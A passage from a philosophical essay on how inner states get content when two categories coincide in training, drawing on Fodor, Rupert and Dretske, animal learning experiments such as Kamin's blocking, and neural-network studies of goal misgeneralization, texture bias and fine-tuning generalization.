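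Even that defence is unavailable for the simple detector with three inputs. A new yellow Porsche and a yellow taxi give it the same inputs, so no change to its weights could make it fire at only one of them. The encyclopedia gives a similar result for people who cannot tell jadeite from nephrite. Each mineral's link to their "jade" state depends on the other's, so on Fodor's theory the state means neither.

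The visual pattern is a further problem. If Porsches looked different, they would no longer set off the detector, but the old pattern still would. If the pattern stopped setting it off, Porsches would stop too, assuming they have no other way to affect it. The dependence is therefore asymmetric, but it favours the pattern over Porsches. If several patterns can each set off the detector independently, none of them is basic and the theory gives the signal no content. Many critics also ask why a fox's power to cause a brain state should depend on a dog's. The theory cannot give the obvious answer, that the state means "dog", because it is supposed to explain why the state has that meaning.

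### The most efficient cause

Rupert (1999), in *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, proposes that a basic inner symbol refers to the natural kind whose members are most efficient at causing it. The success rate of a kind K for a symbol t is

(occasions on which Ks caused t) / (occasions on which Ks caused any symbol at all)

Horses may cause only 5 per cent of someone's "horse" thoughts, with talk and memory causing most of the rest. But when a horse makes this person think of any kind of thing, they nearly always think of horses, so horses' success rate is close to 100 per cent. A cow on a dark night sometimes causes a "horse" thought too, but cows usually cause "cow" thoughts.

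If the yellow Porsche detector had only one symbol, anything that ever set it off would have a success rate of 100 per cent. We therefore count its silence as a second symbol, meaning "no". The table gives success rates for the firing signal at the end of training and after the six new vehicles.

| Category | End of training | After the new vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow Porsche | 4 out of 4 | 5 out of 5 |
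| Yellow car | 4 out of 4 | 6 out of 6 |
| Porsche | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 8 |
| Yellow taxi | none seen | 1 out of 1 |
| G | 4 out of 4 | 6 out of 10 |

At the end of training, G has the same perfect rate as F, because the only members of G that the detector has encountered are the four yellow Porsches. G's rate falls below F's only when the new vehicles arrive. Rupert can also exclude G from the start, since his theory applies only to natural kinds.

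But that restriction probably excludes yellow Porsches too. Rupert counts natural properties as well as natural kinds, but "yellow Porsche" seems to combine a property with a brand. His principle applies to symbols not composed of other symbols, and it always assigns them a natural kind. The detector's signal has no parts, so on his theory it must have some simpler content or none.

Without the restriction, the pattern on the sensor has a success rate at least as high as that of yellow Porsches, because no Porsche sets off the detector without producing that pattern. Another of the encyclopedia's problem cases is a child who has rarely seen a pig but has often heard the question "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" The question may cause "pig" thoughts more efficiently than pigs do. If questions are a linguistic natural kind, Rupert's theory implies that the child's "pig" state refers to the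 question. The theory thus depends heavily on a prior decision about which categories count as natural kinds.

### Can learning give a state a function?

Dretske's 1988 account assumes that learning can give an inner state a function. Learning differs from natural selection, in which some variants leave more copies of themselves than others, because connections in a brain do not reproduce. In the sea slug *Aplysia*, learning mostly strengthens connections that already exist. Lockery and Stich describe how repeatedly pairing activity in one of the slug's touch-sensitive neurons with a shock to the tail strengthens that neuron's link to the gill-withdrawal response. The link from another touch-sensitive neuron does not grow stronger if the experimenter does not pair its activity with the shock.

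According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Justin Garson argued in 2011 that selection does not require copying, only that some items last longer than others because of what they do. Competition between connections in the brain could then give the surviving connections functions, and those functions could determine content.

A standard worry is that such a broad notion of selection covers too much. On a beach, hard rocks last longer than soft ones because they resist the waves, but resisting waves is not their function. Garson replies that selection requires a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting, as competing connections do and scattered rocks mostly do not. Justine Kingsbury argues in *Learning and Selection* (2008) that many kinds of learning are not selection processes, even if some are.

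Trial and error looks more like selection than gradient descent does. A rat tries several movements and keeps the ones that bring food. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, and makes that change. A weight rises because a higher value would reduce the loss, not because it was kept over rival weights that were also tried. So on Garson's theory, it is doubtful that ordinary gradient descent gives weights functions. If an engineer also removed the connections that contributed least, that step would fit the theory better.

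Larry Wright's older analysis counts more things as having functions. On this view, a thing's function is Z if its being there results in Z and it is there because it results in Z. A trained connection could meet this condition, since it has its present strength because that strength reduces the loss. But so could a man's grip on an electrified pole. The grip lets the current through his body, and the current prevents him from letting go, so letting the current through would be the function of his grip. Wright later required that the effect be good in some sense. An effect could be good for an animal because it helps the animal survive, but it is hard to say what a lower loss is good for in the Porsche detector, except what the trainer wants.

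Even if gradient descent does produce functions, it does not produce one for detecting yellow Porsches and a different one for detecting members of G, because both descriptions fit the same reduction in loss. An experimenter can more easily find out which of the features that occurred together in training a learner came to rely on, by presenting those features separately.

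## Pigeons and rats trained on two cues that always occur together

In *Attention in the Pigeon* (1961), the psychologist George Reynolds described an experiment with two pigeons. Pecking at a white triangle on a red background sometimes brought food, and pecking at a white circle on a green background never did. Both birds learned to peck at the first picture and ignore the second. Reynolds then showed them the red background, the green background, the triangle and the circle one at a time, without rewarding any pecks. One bird pecked mainly at the red background, and the other mainly at the triangle.

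Every red picture in Reynolds's training set contained a triangle and no green one did, so "red" and "triangle" were coextensive on the training cases. Since the same training record produced two different detectors, something other than the record must have made the difference, perhaps the birds' eyesight, their earlier experience or chance. The ten training vehicles did not leave this particular choice open, because they included a red Porsche and a yellow van.

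### Six more pigeons

Two pigeons are a small sample, but a recent experiment with six birds had a similar result. Castro, Albrecht-Buehler and Wasserman (2026), in *Focused and distributed*, taught pigeons to sort pictures into two categories by pecking one of two buttons. Each picture was a ring of five coloured circles. One circle always had the colour of the picture's category. Of the other four, three had colours of that category and one had a colour of the opposite category. A bird could therefore sort every training picture correctly by using either the one reliable circle or the majority of the other four.

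All six birds reached 90 per cent accuracy, the fastest two in five days and the slowest in 36. The experimenters then blanked out some circles, or made the reliable circle conflict with most of the others. On average, the birds chose correctly 80 per cent of the time when only the reliable circle was left and 58 per cent when only the other four were. But individual birds differed greatly. Castro and colleagues estimated from each bird's choices how widely it spread its attention, on a scale where 0 means one circle had all the influence and 1 means all five had equal influence. One pigeon scored 0. The two fastest learners, with almost identical training records, scored 0.22 and 0.70.

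Two of the slower birds changed which cue they relied on during the experiment. In their first test, they did very badly with the reliable circle alone and got about 70 per cent right with the other four. By their last test before the final phase, they were perfect with the reliable circle and at chance without it. Castro and colleagues suspect that the test pictures prompted the switch. If so, testing two cues separately can change which one a learner relies on, because the bird can also learn from each test picture.

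Trainers can use this deliberately. In *Attention Shifts in a Maintained Discrimination*, a 1969 report in *Science*, pigeons first got food for pecking during only one combination of coloured light and sound. The experimenters then kept either the light or the sound fixed at its rewarded value while the other went on varying. The fixed cue lost much of its control over the birds' pecking. This method adds training cases in which the two cues no longer coincide. Rat experiments from the same decade showed that the order of training can favour one cue even without such cases.

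### Noise first, light second

Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, reported a series of experiments with hungry rats that had learned to press a bar for food. From time to time a noise, a light or both came on for three minutes and ended in a brief electric shock. A rat that expects a shock presses less, so Kamin measured learning by

suppression ratio = presses during the signal / (presses during the signal + presses in the three minutes before it)

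A ratio of 0.5 means the signal made no difference, and 0 means the rat stopped pressing altogether. The table gives the median ratio for each group the first time the light came on alone.

| First stage | Second stage | Ratio for the light alone |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, 16 trials | Noise and light together, 8 trials | 0.45 |
| Noise and light together, 8 trials | Noise, 16 trials | 0.25 |
| None | Noise and light together, 8 trials | 0.05 |
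| Noise, 24 trials | None | 0.44 |

Rats that had been shocked only after noise and light together were very frightened of the light. Rats that had first learned about the noise alone reacted to the light no more than rats that had never been shocked after it. Kamin called this blocking, since the earlier training seemed to block learning about the added cue. He mentions very similar results with pigeons from H. M. Jenkins's work in the same laboratory.

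The first two groups are the most useful for comparing categories, because they had the same 24 trials in a different order. The light never came on without the noise, so "noise" and "noise or light" applied to the same training trials in both groups. Yet the rats that began with the noise learned to respond to little else, while those that began with the pair also responded to the light. Kamin found from control groups that the second group's ratio was 0.25, and not closer to 0.05, because four days passed between its last trial with the light and the test.

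Kamin's data refuted his first guess, which was that the noise took up so much of the rats' attention that they never noticed the light. When the light first joined the noise, the median ratio among 153 rats rose from 0.02 to about 0.15, before they could have learned whether the light mattered. They had noticed the light, and it made them slightly less afraid. So a pigeon's pecking at red doesn't show that it failed to see the triangle, although Reynolds's title may suggest this. The word "attention" is also ambiguous. In *Blocking the Acquisition of Stimulus Control in Operant Discrimination Learning*, vom Saal (1967) counted at least five uses of it in research on animal learning.

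Kamin's better explanation was that animals learn about a cue only if what follows surprises them. Rats that already expect a shock after the noise have nothing to learn from the light. To test this, he trained rats on the noise with a 1-milliampere shock, then raised the shock to 4 milliamperes when he added the light. Blocking almost disappeared, with a ratio of 0.14 for the light alone. The ratio was 0.36 in rats that had the stronger shock from the start, so the change in the shock mattered more than its strength.

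### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into an equation. Each cue i has a strength Vᵢ, which measures how far the animal has learned to expect the outcome from that cue. After each trial, every cue that was present changes by

change in Vᵢ = αᵢ(λ − ΣV)

Here αᵢ is the learning rate for the cue, λ is the maximum strength that the outcome can support, and ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present on that trial. The term in brackets is the surprise, which is the same for every cue present, so when one cue already predicts the outcome, the others gain less strength.

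Let two cues, A and B, each have a learning rate of 0.2, and let λ be 1. If A occurs alone, its strength is 0.2 after one trial, 0.36 after two and about 0.99 after twenty. If B is then added, only about 0.01 of surprise is left for the two cues to split, so B gains only about 0.006 in total, however long the training lasts. If A and B occur together from the start, each gains 0.2 on the first trial and 0.12 on the second, and both level off at 0.5.

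If the pair comes first and A alone afterwards, A rises from 0.5 to 0.99, but B stays at 0.5 because the rule changes only cues that are present. This matches the direction of the difference between Kamin's first two groups. The rule also fits the result with the stronger shock. If λ rises from 1 to 2 when B is added, the two cues share 1 unit of surprise, and B reaches about 0.5.

One cue can also gain most of the strength when neither has been trained beforehand. Ivan Pavlov had reported that when a strong and a weak cue occur together, the weak one may end up with no effect by itself, which psychologists call overshadowing. Kamin produced it by pairing the light with a noise of only 50 decibels. After eight trials the ratio was 0.03 for the light and 0.42 for the noise. Under the rule, the two cues divide the maximum in proportion to their learning rates, so rates of 0.4 and 0.1 lead to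 strengths of 0.8 and 0.2. But Kamin found no overshadowing with the stronger shock, and Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) list other experiments in which it faded with longer training or longer presentation of the cues.

Equal learning rates would have made both of Reynolds's pigeons respond equally to red and to the triangle. The rule produces one bird that responds to red and one that responds to the triangle only if the learning rates or the starting strengths differ. For example, if red started with a strength of 0.8 for one bird, the triangle could gain only 0.1. The rule works much like the update for the simple yellow Porsche detector with three inputs. In both, the outcome depends on the starting state and the order of the training cases, as well as on which cases were included.

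The rule doesn't fit all of Kamin's data. Because it adds up the strengths of the cues, a new light with no strength should have left the rats' fear of the noise unchanged, but their fear fell a little. Kamin also found that blocked rats had learned a small amount about the light. When he later paired the light alone with shock, they learned faster than rats that had never had it with the noise. One trial with the light and noise together produced as much of this advantage as eight did, which makes sense if the new light made the shock slightly surprising only the first time.

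### Fifteen failures to find blocking

For decades psychologists required any theory of learning to explain blocking. *The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) describes fifteen attempts to produce it in mice and rats, none of which gave a statistically significant result. The experiments took place in three laboratories, some using shocks and others food. The last experiment used 60 rats, followed a plan registered in advance, and copied a published experiment as closely as possible. The combined data were between seven and eight times as probable if there was no blocking as if there was.

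Maes and colleagues concluded that blocking depends on conditions nobody has properly identified, though they did not deny that it exists. They also suggested that some earlier successes came from poor control groups. Kamin's usual control group had no first stage, so it had received fewer shocks by the time the light appeared. The other rats may have learned less about the light because they were more used to being shocked. This is a fair worry, but Kamin also reports that earlier training on the noise did not affect how rats learned about the light when it came alone. If getting used to shocks were the explanation, it should have slowed that learning too.

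In *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking*, Soto replied that most of the failures should have been expected. In ten of the fifteen experiments, both cues in the pair were sounds. Several newer theories imply that animals tend to treat similar cues as a single whole, not as two parts whose strengths add up. Blocking should then be weak, either because what the animals learned about A carries over only partly to A and B together, or because they treat A, B and the pair as much the same thing. In three more experiments, including the exact copy, even the control animals hardly responded to the added cue, so there was no room for a lower response in the others. That leaves two experiments unexplained, both in mice.

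Maes, Krypotos and colleagues, in *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, replied that other researchers had found blocking with two sounds, and that no one had tested in rodents whether it matters if the cues are of the same kind. They also calculated that if blocking were as large as in similar published studies, the chance of missing it in all ten experiments would be below 0.01 per cent. That figure is probably too low, because journals tend to publish successes, which makes published effects look larger than they are, as Maes and colleagues had suggested about blocking. Still, Soto's theories are better at explaining the failures afterwards than at predicting them, because they don't specify how similar two cues must be before blocking vanishes.

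The two remaining experiments used a light to block a tone. Sanderson, Jones and Austen (2016), in *The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking*, found reliable blocking in mice, but a light had to be trained long after the animals' response to it had levelled off. This may explain the two failures. It is also hard to reconcile with the simplest reading of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, on which a cue at full strength cannot get any stronger. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, raises further doubts about the failed experiments, including their use of several test trials. Kamin used only the first trial, because an animal starts to learn from the missing shock as soon as the test begins.

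Blocking has also been suggested as a reason why people ignore the sounds that lifts make. According to *Ears Wide Shut*, none of more than 1,100 people had realised that the sound of an arriving lift indicates its direction. They may have already learned to rely on another cue. But nobody controlled what they learned first, and they may never have paid attention to the sounds.

The argument about categories requires only that the order of training sometimes determines which of two coinciding cues an animal relies on, and Kamin's results support this well. To find out which cue a particular animal relies on, an experimenter still has to present the cues separately, because the results don't justify inferring it from the order of training.

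### What the pecking means

Blocking gives some support to Dretske's idea that a state's content depends on which of the things it indicated explains its control over behaviour. The noise and the light were paired with the shock equally often on the eight trials with both cues, but the light gained almost no control over the rats' behaviour. Experiments can show that this was because of what the rats had already learned about the noise. So two conditions can coincide throughout a stage of training yet not explain the animal's later behaviour equally well.

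These experiments, however, depend on cues the animal can sense separately. For Reynolds's pigeons, the counterpart of G is "white triangle on red, or not among the training pictures". All four test displays were new, so all four belong to it, and a bird that ignored plain green made an error if its pecking meant G. But nobody could test G as Reynolds tested red and the triangle because, as with the vehicles, no sense organ registers whether something was among the training cases. A pigeon may be able to tell familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones, but an exact copy of a training picture looks familiar and still belongs to G.

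Even with red and the triangle, the tests show only which category of things each bird responds to. Something can respond to a stimulus without representing it, as skin does when it tans in ultraviolet light. If the first pigeon pecked at a white disc under a red lamp, nothing in the tests would make that an error.

The two birds' signals might even have had the same content, such as "pecking here brings food", much as the frog's signal means "frog food" on Millikan's theory. In that case, one bird used colour as evidence of food, the other used shape, and both were wrong during the test, when no food came. On a theory like Neander's, in which content depends on what the senses respond to, one signal more plausibly meant "red" and the other "triangle", and both birds were right. Reynolds's counts of pecks fit either account.

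## Neural networks trained where two categories coincide

According to a well-known story, the US Army trained a neural network to pick out photographs of camouflaged tanks. The network correctly sorted all its training photographs and another hundred it had never seen, but it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. It had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the rest on sunny days.

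The tank story is probably untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992, and they contradict one another. In some, the network learned to tell the time of day from shadows, while in others it responded to a difference in darkness between two rolls of film. The story probably began with a question Edward Fredkin asked about some early research at a conference in the 1960s. The researchers had chosen their photographs in a way that avoided the problem. A similar story, about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, comes from a real experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a bad network to see whether people would notice.

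In more recent experiments, researchers train neural networks on cases where two categories coincide, then test the networks on cases where the categories differ, as Reynolds did with his pigeons.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end, beside a wall, so heading for the coin and heading for the end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the network generally ran past it to the end of the level.

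A player running to the right sometimes hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a rerun of the experiment in which the trained network got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels and a baseline player in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may only mean that the trained network was better at staying alive.

The network had two outputs: an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how many points were still to come. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The player reached the wall 114 times and went straight through it every time, although the critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall. So in a single training run, the actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned to predict points at the wall, and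 neither was responding to the coin.

In another test, the network learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so colour influenced its choice more than shape did.

### How many separating levels it takes

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the network went for the coin far more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a network trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of the level later went for coins anywhere in the level.

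In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that usually lay in the top left corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse kept heading for the corner until about 10 per cent of the training mazes had the cheese somewhere else. When the cheese usually lay on a dish instead, the mouse learned to head for the cheese once about 1 per cent of the mazes had it away from the dish.

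Rare exceptions may not help training select "cheese" over "corner". Suppose rewards are scaled so that no maze is worth more than 1, and let α be the share of training mazes in which the cheese is away from the corner. A mouse that always runs to the corner then falls short of the best possible average reward by at most α. If training stops once the shortfall is no larger than some tolerance ε, and α is also no larger than ε, the mouse can pass while ignoring the cheese, even though "cheese" and "corner" are only nearly coextensive on the training mazes.

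Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried training on the mazes where the mouse did worst. For each maze they estimated

regret = best possible score in the maze − the mouse's score in the maze

and a second program kept selecting mazes with high regret. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese has moved, so the program selects such mazes even if they are rare. In the corner experiment, every version of this method worked when 1 per cent of the original mazes separated the two goals. The most advanced version, which calculated the best possible score exactly, worked in all three games they tested, even when only one level in 100,000 did so.

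The method assumes that the trainer can run the mazes that separate cheese from the corner, and that the reward in them is correct. It finds those mazes, but the trainer still decides that cheese earns the point and the corner doesn't, much like showing the yellow Porsche detector a taxi labeled "no". The method also doesn't rule out the category "cheese, or the corner in any maze outside the training".

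### A cat with an elephant's skin

In ordinary photographs, a cat has both a cat's shape and a cat's fur. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated the two by giving the shape of one object the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed 1,280 of these pictures to people and to four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The table counts only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

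| Viewer | Answers that matched the shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50, trained on repainted photographs | 81% |

Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A network trained on the repainted images relied mostly on shape, whereas a network of the same design trained on the original photographs had relied mostly on texture. Classifying the originals required little use of shape. Even a network that could only look at patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its first five guesses for 70 per cent of them, but for only 10 per cent of the repainted images.

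Seven years later, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues disputed the result in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). They pointed out that the texture in the mixed pictures included pieces of outline and colour, and filled the background as well as the object. People had also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to judge by shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. Without fine texture, a standard ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its original accuracy. When they cut each photograph into a coarse grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall shape, the network kept 83 per cent. With a finer grid, which also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel, it kept only 28 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for people and 62 per cent for a ResNet-50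 trained with newer methods. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks relied mainly on local shape, which the choice between "shape" and "texture" had left out.

Their test has a weakness that Geirhos and colleagues had tried to avoid. Networks do badly on silhouettes and line drawings partly because these look unlike the pictures they were trained on, and so does a shuffled photograph. The fall to 28 per cent may therefore exaggerate the role of local shape. The dispute is also partly about words, since Geirhos and colleagues count a picture filled with many bottles as bottle texture, although each bottle has a shape. The network may also be using a third category, which a test that offers only two cannot identify.

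### Fifty networks that differ only in their seed

The networks might have relied on texture because it was the better cue in the photographs. But networks trained on exactly the same cases can also differ. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained fifty copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random elements of training. On ordinary test photographs the copies were almost equally accurate, at about 75.9 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.11. On photographs with added pixelation, simulated snow and other corruptions, their accuracy sometimes varied about ten times as much. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs didn't reliably predict its accuracy on corrupted ones.

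D'Amour and colleagues explain the problem with a model of an epidemic that has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early on, when nearly everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at the rate

β − 1/D

Suppose the early figures show a rate of 0.25 a day. A β of 1.25 with a D of one day fits them as well as a β of 0.35 with a D of ten days. But about 2 per cent of the population is infectious at the peak with the first pair of values, and about 36 per cent with the second. More careful fitting to the same early figures cannot distinguish the two pairs, but a separate study of how long patients stay infectious could. Neither pair is gerrymandered, so a ban on contrived hypotheses would not help to choose between them.

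Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, examined the role of design and chance with 270 small networks that sorted strings of brackets. One possible rule accepts any string with as many opening brackets as closing ones. A stricter rule also requires that, reading from left to right, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. The test strings, such as "())(()", satisfied only the first.

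All the networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on fresh strings of the training kind. On the test strings, most networks followed either the counting rule or the nesting rule. Networks with one layer never learned nesting, while those with two or three layers learned either rule, depending on their settings and their seed. One setting was weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each update and is often said to favour simple solutions. It made counting more likely in networks with one or three layers, but nesting more likely in networks with two. Which rule is simpler thus seems to depend on the network, much as the simplicity of a definition depends on the language.

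A few one-layer networks, all trained without weight decay, accepted a test string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. They can't have used this rule on strings like those in training, because it wrongly accepts half of the strings that should be rejected. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule survived from an early stage of training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. These networks followed one rule for familiar strings and another for the rest, so their response category was a little like G, though far less gerrymandered.

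The same split appears in grammar. To turn "The unicorn that can swim does sing" into a question, English speakers move the main verb's auxiliary to the front and get "Does the unicorn that can swim sing?" A learner who moves the first auxiliary gets "Can the unicorn that swim does sing?" Li and colleagues trained 79 language models on sentences for which the two rules give the same question, and some models followed one rule and some the other. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) sets up a similar test with real text in English, German, Russian and Japanese. One version of a Wikipedia corpus leaves out the sentences that favour rules based on grammatical structure, and another of the same length includes them, so any difference between the resulting models should come from those sentences.

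### Patterns that people cannot see

A category can also coincide with patterns that no person would think of testing. Freiesleben discusses evidence of such patterns, including certain textures, in 2019 work by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues. In one experiment, Ilyas and colleagues made slight changes to photographs that people did not notice but that caused a network to mistake a dog for a cat, for example. They labelled the altered dog "cat" and trained a new network only on pictures altered and relabelled in this way. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person. Yet the new network classified ordinary photographs far better than chance, so the invisible changes must have contained patterns that real cats also have.

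This case resembles Cappelen and Dever's imaginary StopSignDetector, whose light responds to a property too complicated for people to grasp. The network misclassifies the altered dog if its "cat" signal means "cat", but classifies it correctly if the signal means the invisible pattern.

Cameron Buckner asked in 2020 whether such patterns are artefacts of how networks process images or real features that science could investigate. The test for natural kinds gives a partial answer. Findings about the patterns carry over from altered photographs to ordinary ones and from one network to another, so the patterns are not accidents of a single training run. But a natural kind should support conclusions about more than one thing. If the pattern helps only to predict labels in photographs from one collection, it may reflect cameras and photographers more than cats. If it also predicted an animal's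 ancestry or diet, there would be a good case for calling it real, even if no one could see it. Freiesleben also mentions Boge's more cautious view that networks develop stand-ins, which function like a concept in some contexts without capturing its meaning.

### Why networks do not learn G

A bracket network that follows the counting rule accepts every test string, and so would a detector of G's counterpart, "properly nested, or not among the training strings." The two differ over new strings with unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The networks rejected almost all of these, so they had not learned G's counterpart. Any ordinary test on new cases whose correct answer is "no" shows the same thing.

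No network that takes only photographs as input could learn G exactly, because a new vehicle can look identical to one in the training set. The nearest category a camera could detect is "looks like a yellow Porsche, or matches none of the training images", which a large enough network could represent. Freiesleben notes that networks can fit random noise perfectly, so the explanation can't be that such a category is too complicated for them.

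The explanation is that each lesson spreads to similar cases. Let f(x) be the network's score for image x before it decides whether to fire. After a small update on a training image x with label y, the score for another image x′ changes by approximately

η(y − p) × (∇f(x) · ∇f(x′))

Here η and p are the step size and the current probability of "yes", as before, and the last term measures how much the two images depend on the same weights in the same way. In the simple detector with three inputs, this term is 2 both for the old red Porsche paired with itself and for the old red Porsche paired with a new one. Training the detector to answer "no" to the old Porsche therefore lowers its score for the new one by the same amount. To learn G, the detector would have to score the two cars differently, and no label trains it to do so.

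Architecture, the optimiser and earlier training all affect which cases a network treats as similar. For instance, an image network that connects only neighbouring points picks up local patterns easily because it processes nearby pixels together. Gradient descent adjusts the weights a network already has, so new training can build on what the network learned earlier, such as how to recognise wheels and colours.

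*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) offers a way to measure the resulting preference for simple patterns. Small language models learned from text that contained both correct and false answers to problems. The measure is the share of probability a trained model gave to the correct answers, with 50 per cent meaning no preference. In one condition the false answers were random errors, and in the other they all followed one wrong rule.

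| Size of model (parameters) | Random errors | Errors from one rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 59.4% | 50.1% |

All but the smallest models preferred correct answers to random errors, but none preferred them to a consistent falsehood. The models apparently favoured patterns that a short rule could capture, whether or not those patterns were true. When the errors followed several different rules, comparing the correct answer with one false answer at a time made the models look more and more accurate because each false answer had become rarer, even though the correct answers' total share was falling.

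If the yellow Porsche detector has a similar preference, that would work against a category with a long list of exceptions, such as "yellow Porsche, or this van, or that lorry". It would do little to decide between "yellow Porsche", "yellow car" and "yellow sports car", which are about equally regular.

### Training two networks to disagree

Instead of waiting to see which category a network picks up, a trainer can look for several at once. One way is to train two networks that must agree on the labelled cases and disagree on new, unlabelled ones. Let p₁(x) and p₂(x) be the probabilities that the two networks give to "yes" for image x. The trainer minimises

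L = L₁ + L₂ + λ × the average over new images of −log[p₁(x)(1 − p₂(x)) + (1 − p₁(x))p₂(x)]

L₁ and L₂ are the networks' ordinary losses on the labelled cases. The expression in square brackets is the probability that the two give different answers, and λ sets how much disagreement matters. The penalty for a new taxi is about 1.71 if both networks give it a probability of 0.9, but about 0.20 if one gives it 0.9 and the other 0.1. One network might end up responding to yellow cars and the other only to yellow Porsches, and the trainer could then choose between them by labelling a taxi.

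However, the formula rewards disagreement about everything new. Suppose the first network has learned F. A second network that disagrees with it about every new vehicle must fire at yellow Porsches in T and, outside T, at everything except yellow Porsches. This category has the same form as grue. In practice, the networks' bias toward simple patterns makes this result unlikely, at least when λ is not too large. The method can therefore produce sensible rivals only because the networks are already biased toward some categories over others, and whoever labels the taxi must still choose between those rivals.

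### From economics to politics

Fine-tuning takes a large language model that has already been trained on a vast amount of text and trains it further on a small set of examples. These examples usually fit both a narrow category and a broad one. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat fine-tuned a model on 200 dry economics questions with answers that leaned either right or left. The right-leaning examples fit both "right-leaning answers about economics" and "right-leaning answers". The model then gave right-wing or left-wing answers on subjects far from economics. Graham and colleagues found similar effects with examples about music, such as a preference for country music, and with examples that favoured pseudoscience over science.

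Nothing in the 200 answers connected taxes with any other subject, so earlier training probably explains why the model learned the broad category. In the text that a model first learns from, people with right-leaning views on taxes often have right-leaning views on other subjects. These views form a cluster of the kind Boyd described, so training a model slightly towards one of them may also move it towards the others.

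Later work suggests that this spread is fairly regular. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) is about fine-tuning that gives a model a persona, a characteristic way of responding. How often the persona appears on subjects outside the training can often be predicted from how often it appears on the training subject, by a relation of the form

Φ⁻¹(rate outside) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(rate inside)

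The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. If a were −1 and b were 1, a persona that appeared 84 per cent of the time on the training subject would appear 50 per cent of the time elsewhere. Weight decay and limits on how the weights could change mostly left this relation unchanged, so they reduced the spread only by making the model learn less. Changing which layers could be trained did alter the relation, so the same examples can make a model generalize more or less broadly depending on which layers learn from them.

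The order of training matters too, as it did for Kamin's rats. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model learns a new way of responding from examples that all begin with the same piece of text, called a prefix. The examples fit both "respond this way after this prefix" and "always respond this way". If earlier training changed the model's default persona, the new way of responding carries over more to prompts without the prefix. The model's internal states for the prefix and for the default also become more alike. Training the model on unrelated text to respond similarly with and without the prefix has the same effect.

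### Looking inside the network

Behavioural tests cover only the cases someone thinks to try, but examining a network's internal states might show directly which category it has learned. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides the methods for doing this into those that observe the network and those that intervene in it.

To probe a network, a researcher records its internal activity for many images and trains a second, very simple classifier to predict from that activity whether each image shows, say, a yellow Porsche. If the classifier succeeds, the activity carries that information in a form that a simple classifier can use. But on the ten training vehicles, a probe for F and a probe for G would have the same labels and so be the same probe, just as training on F and training on G were the same process. To get two different probes, the researcher has to add new vehicles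 and label them according to one category or the other.

Probing with enough new vehicles can rule out some claims about what information a detector's state carries. In the simple detector, a yellow Porsche and a yellow taxi produce identical inputs, so no probe could tell them apart. The detector's state therefore cannot carry the information that a car is a Porsche and not a taxi. On a theory like Neander's, this counts strongly against the state having the content "yellow Porsche".

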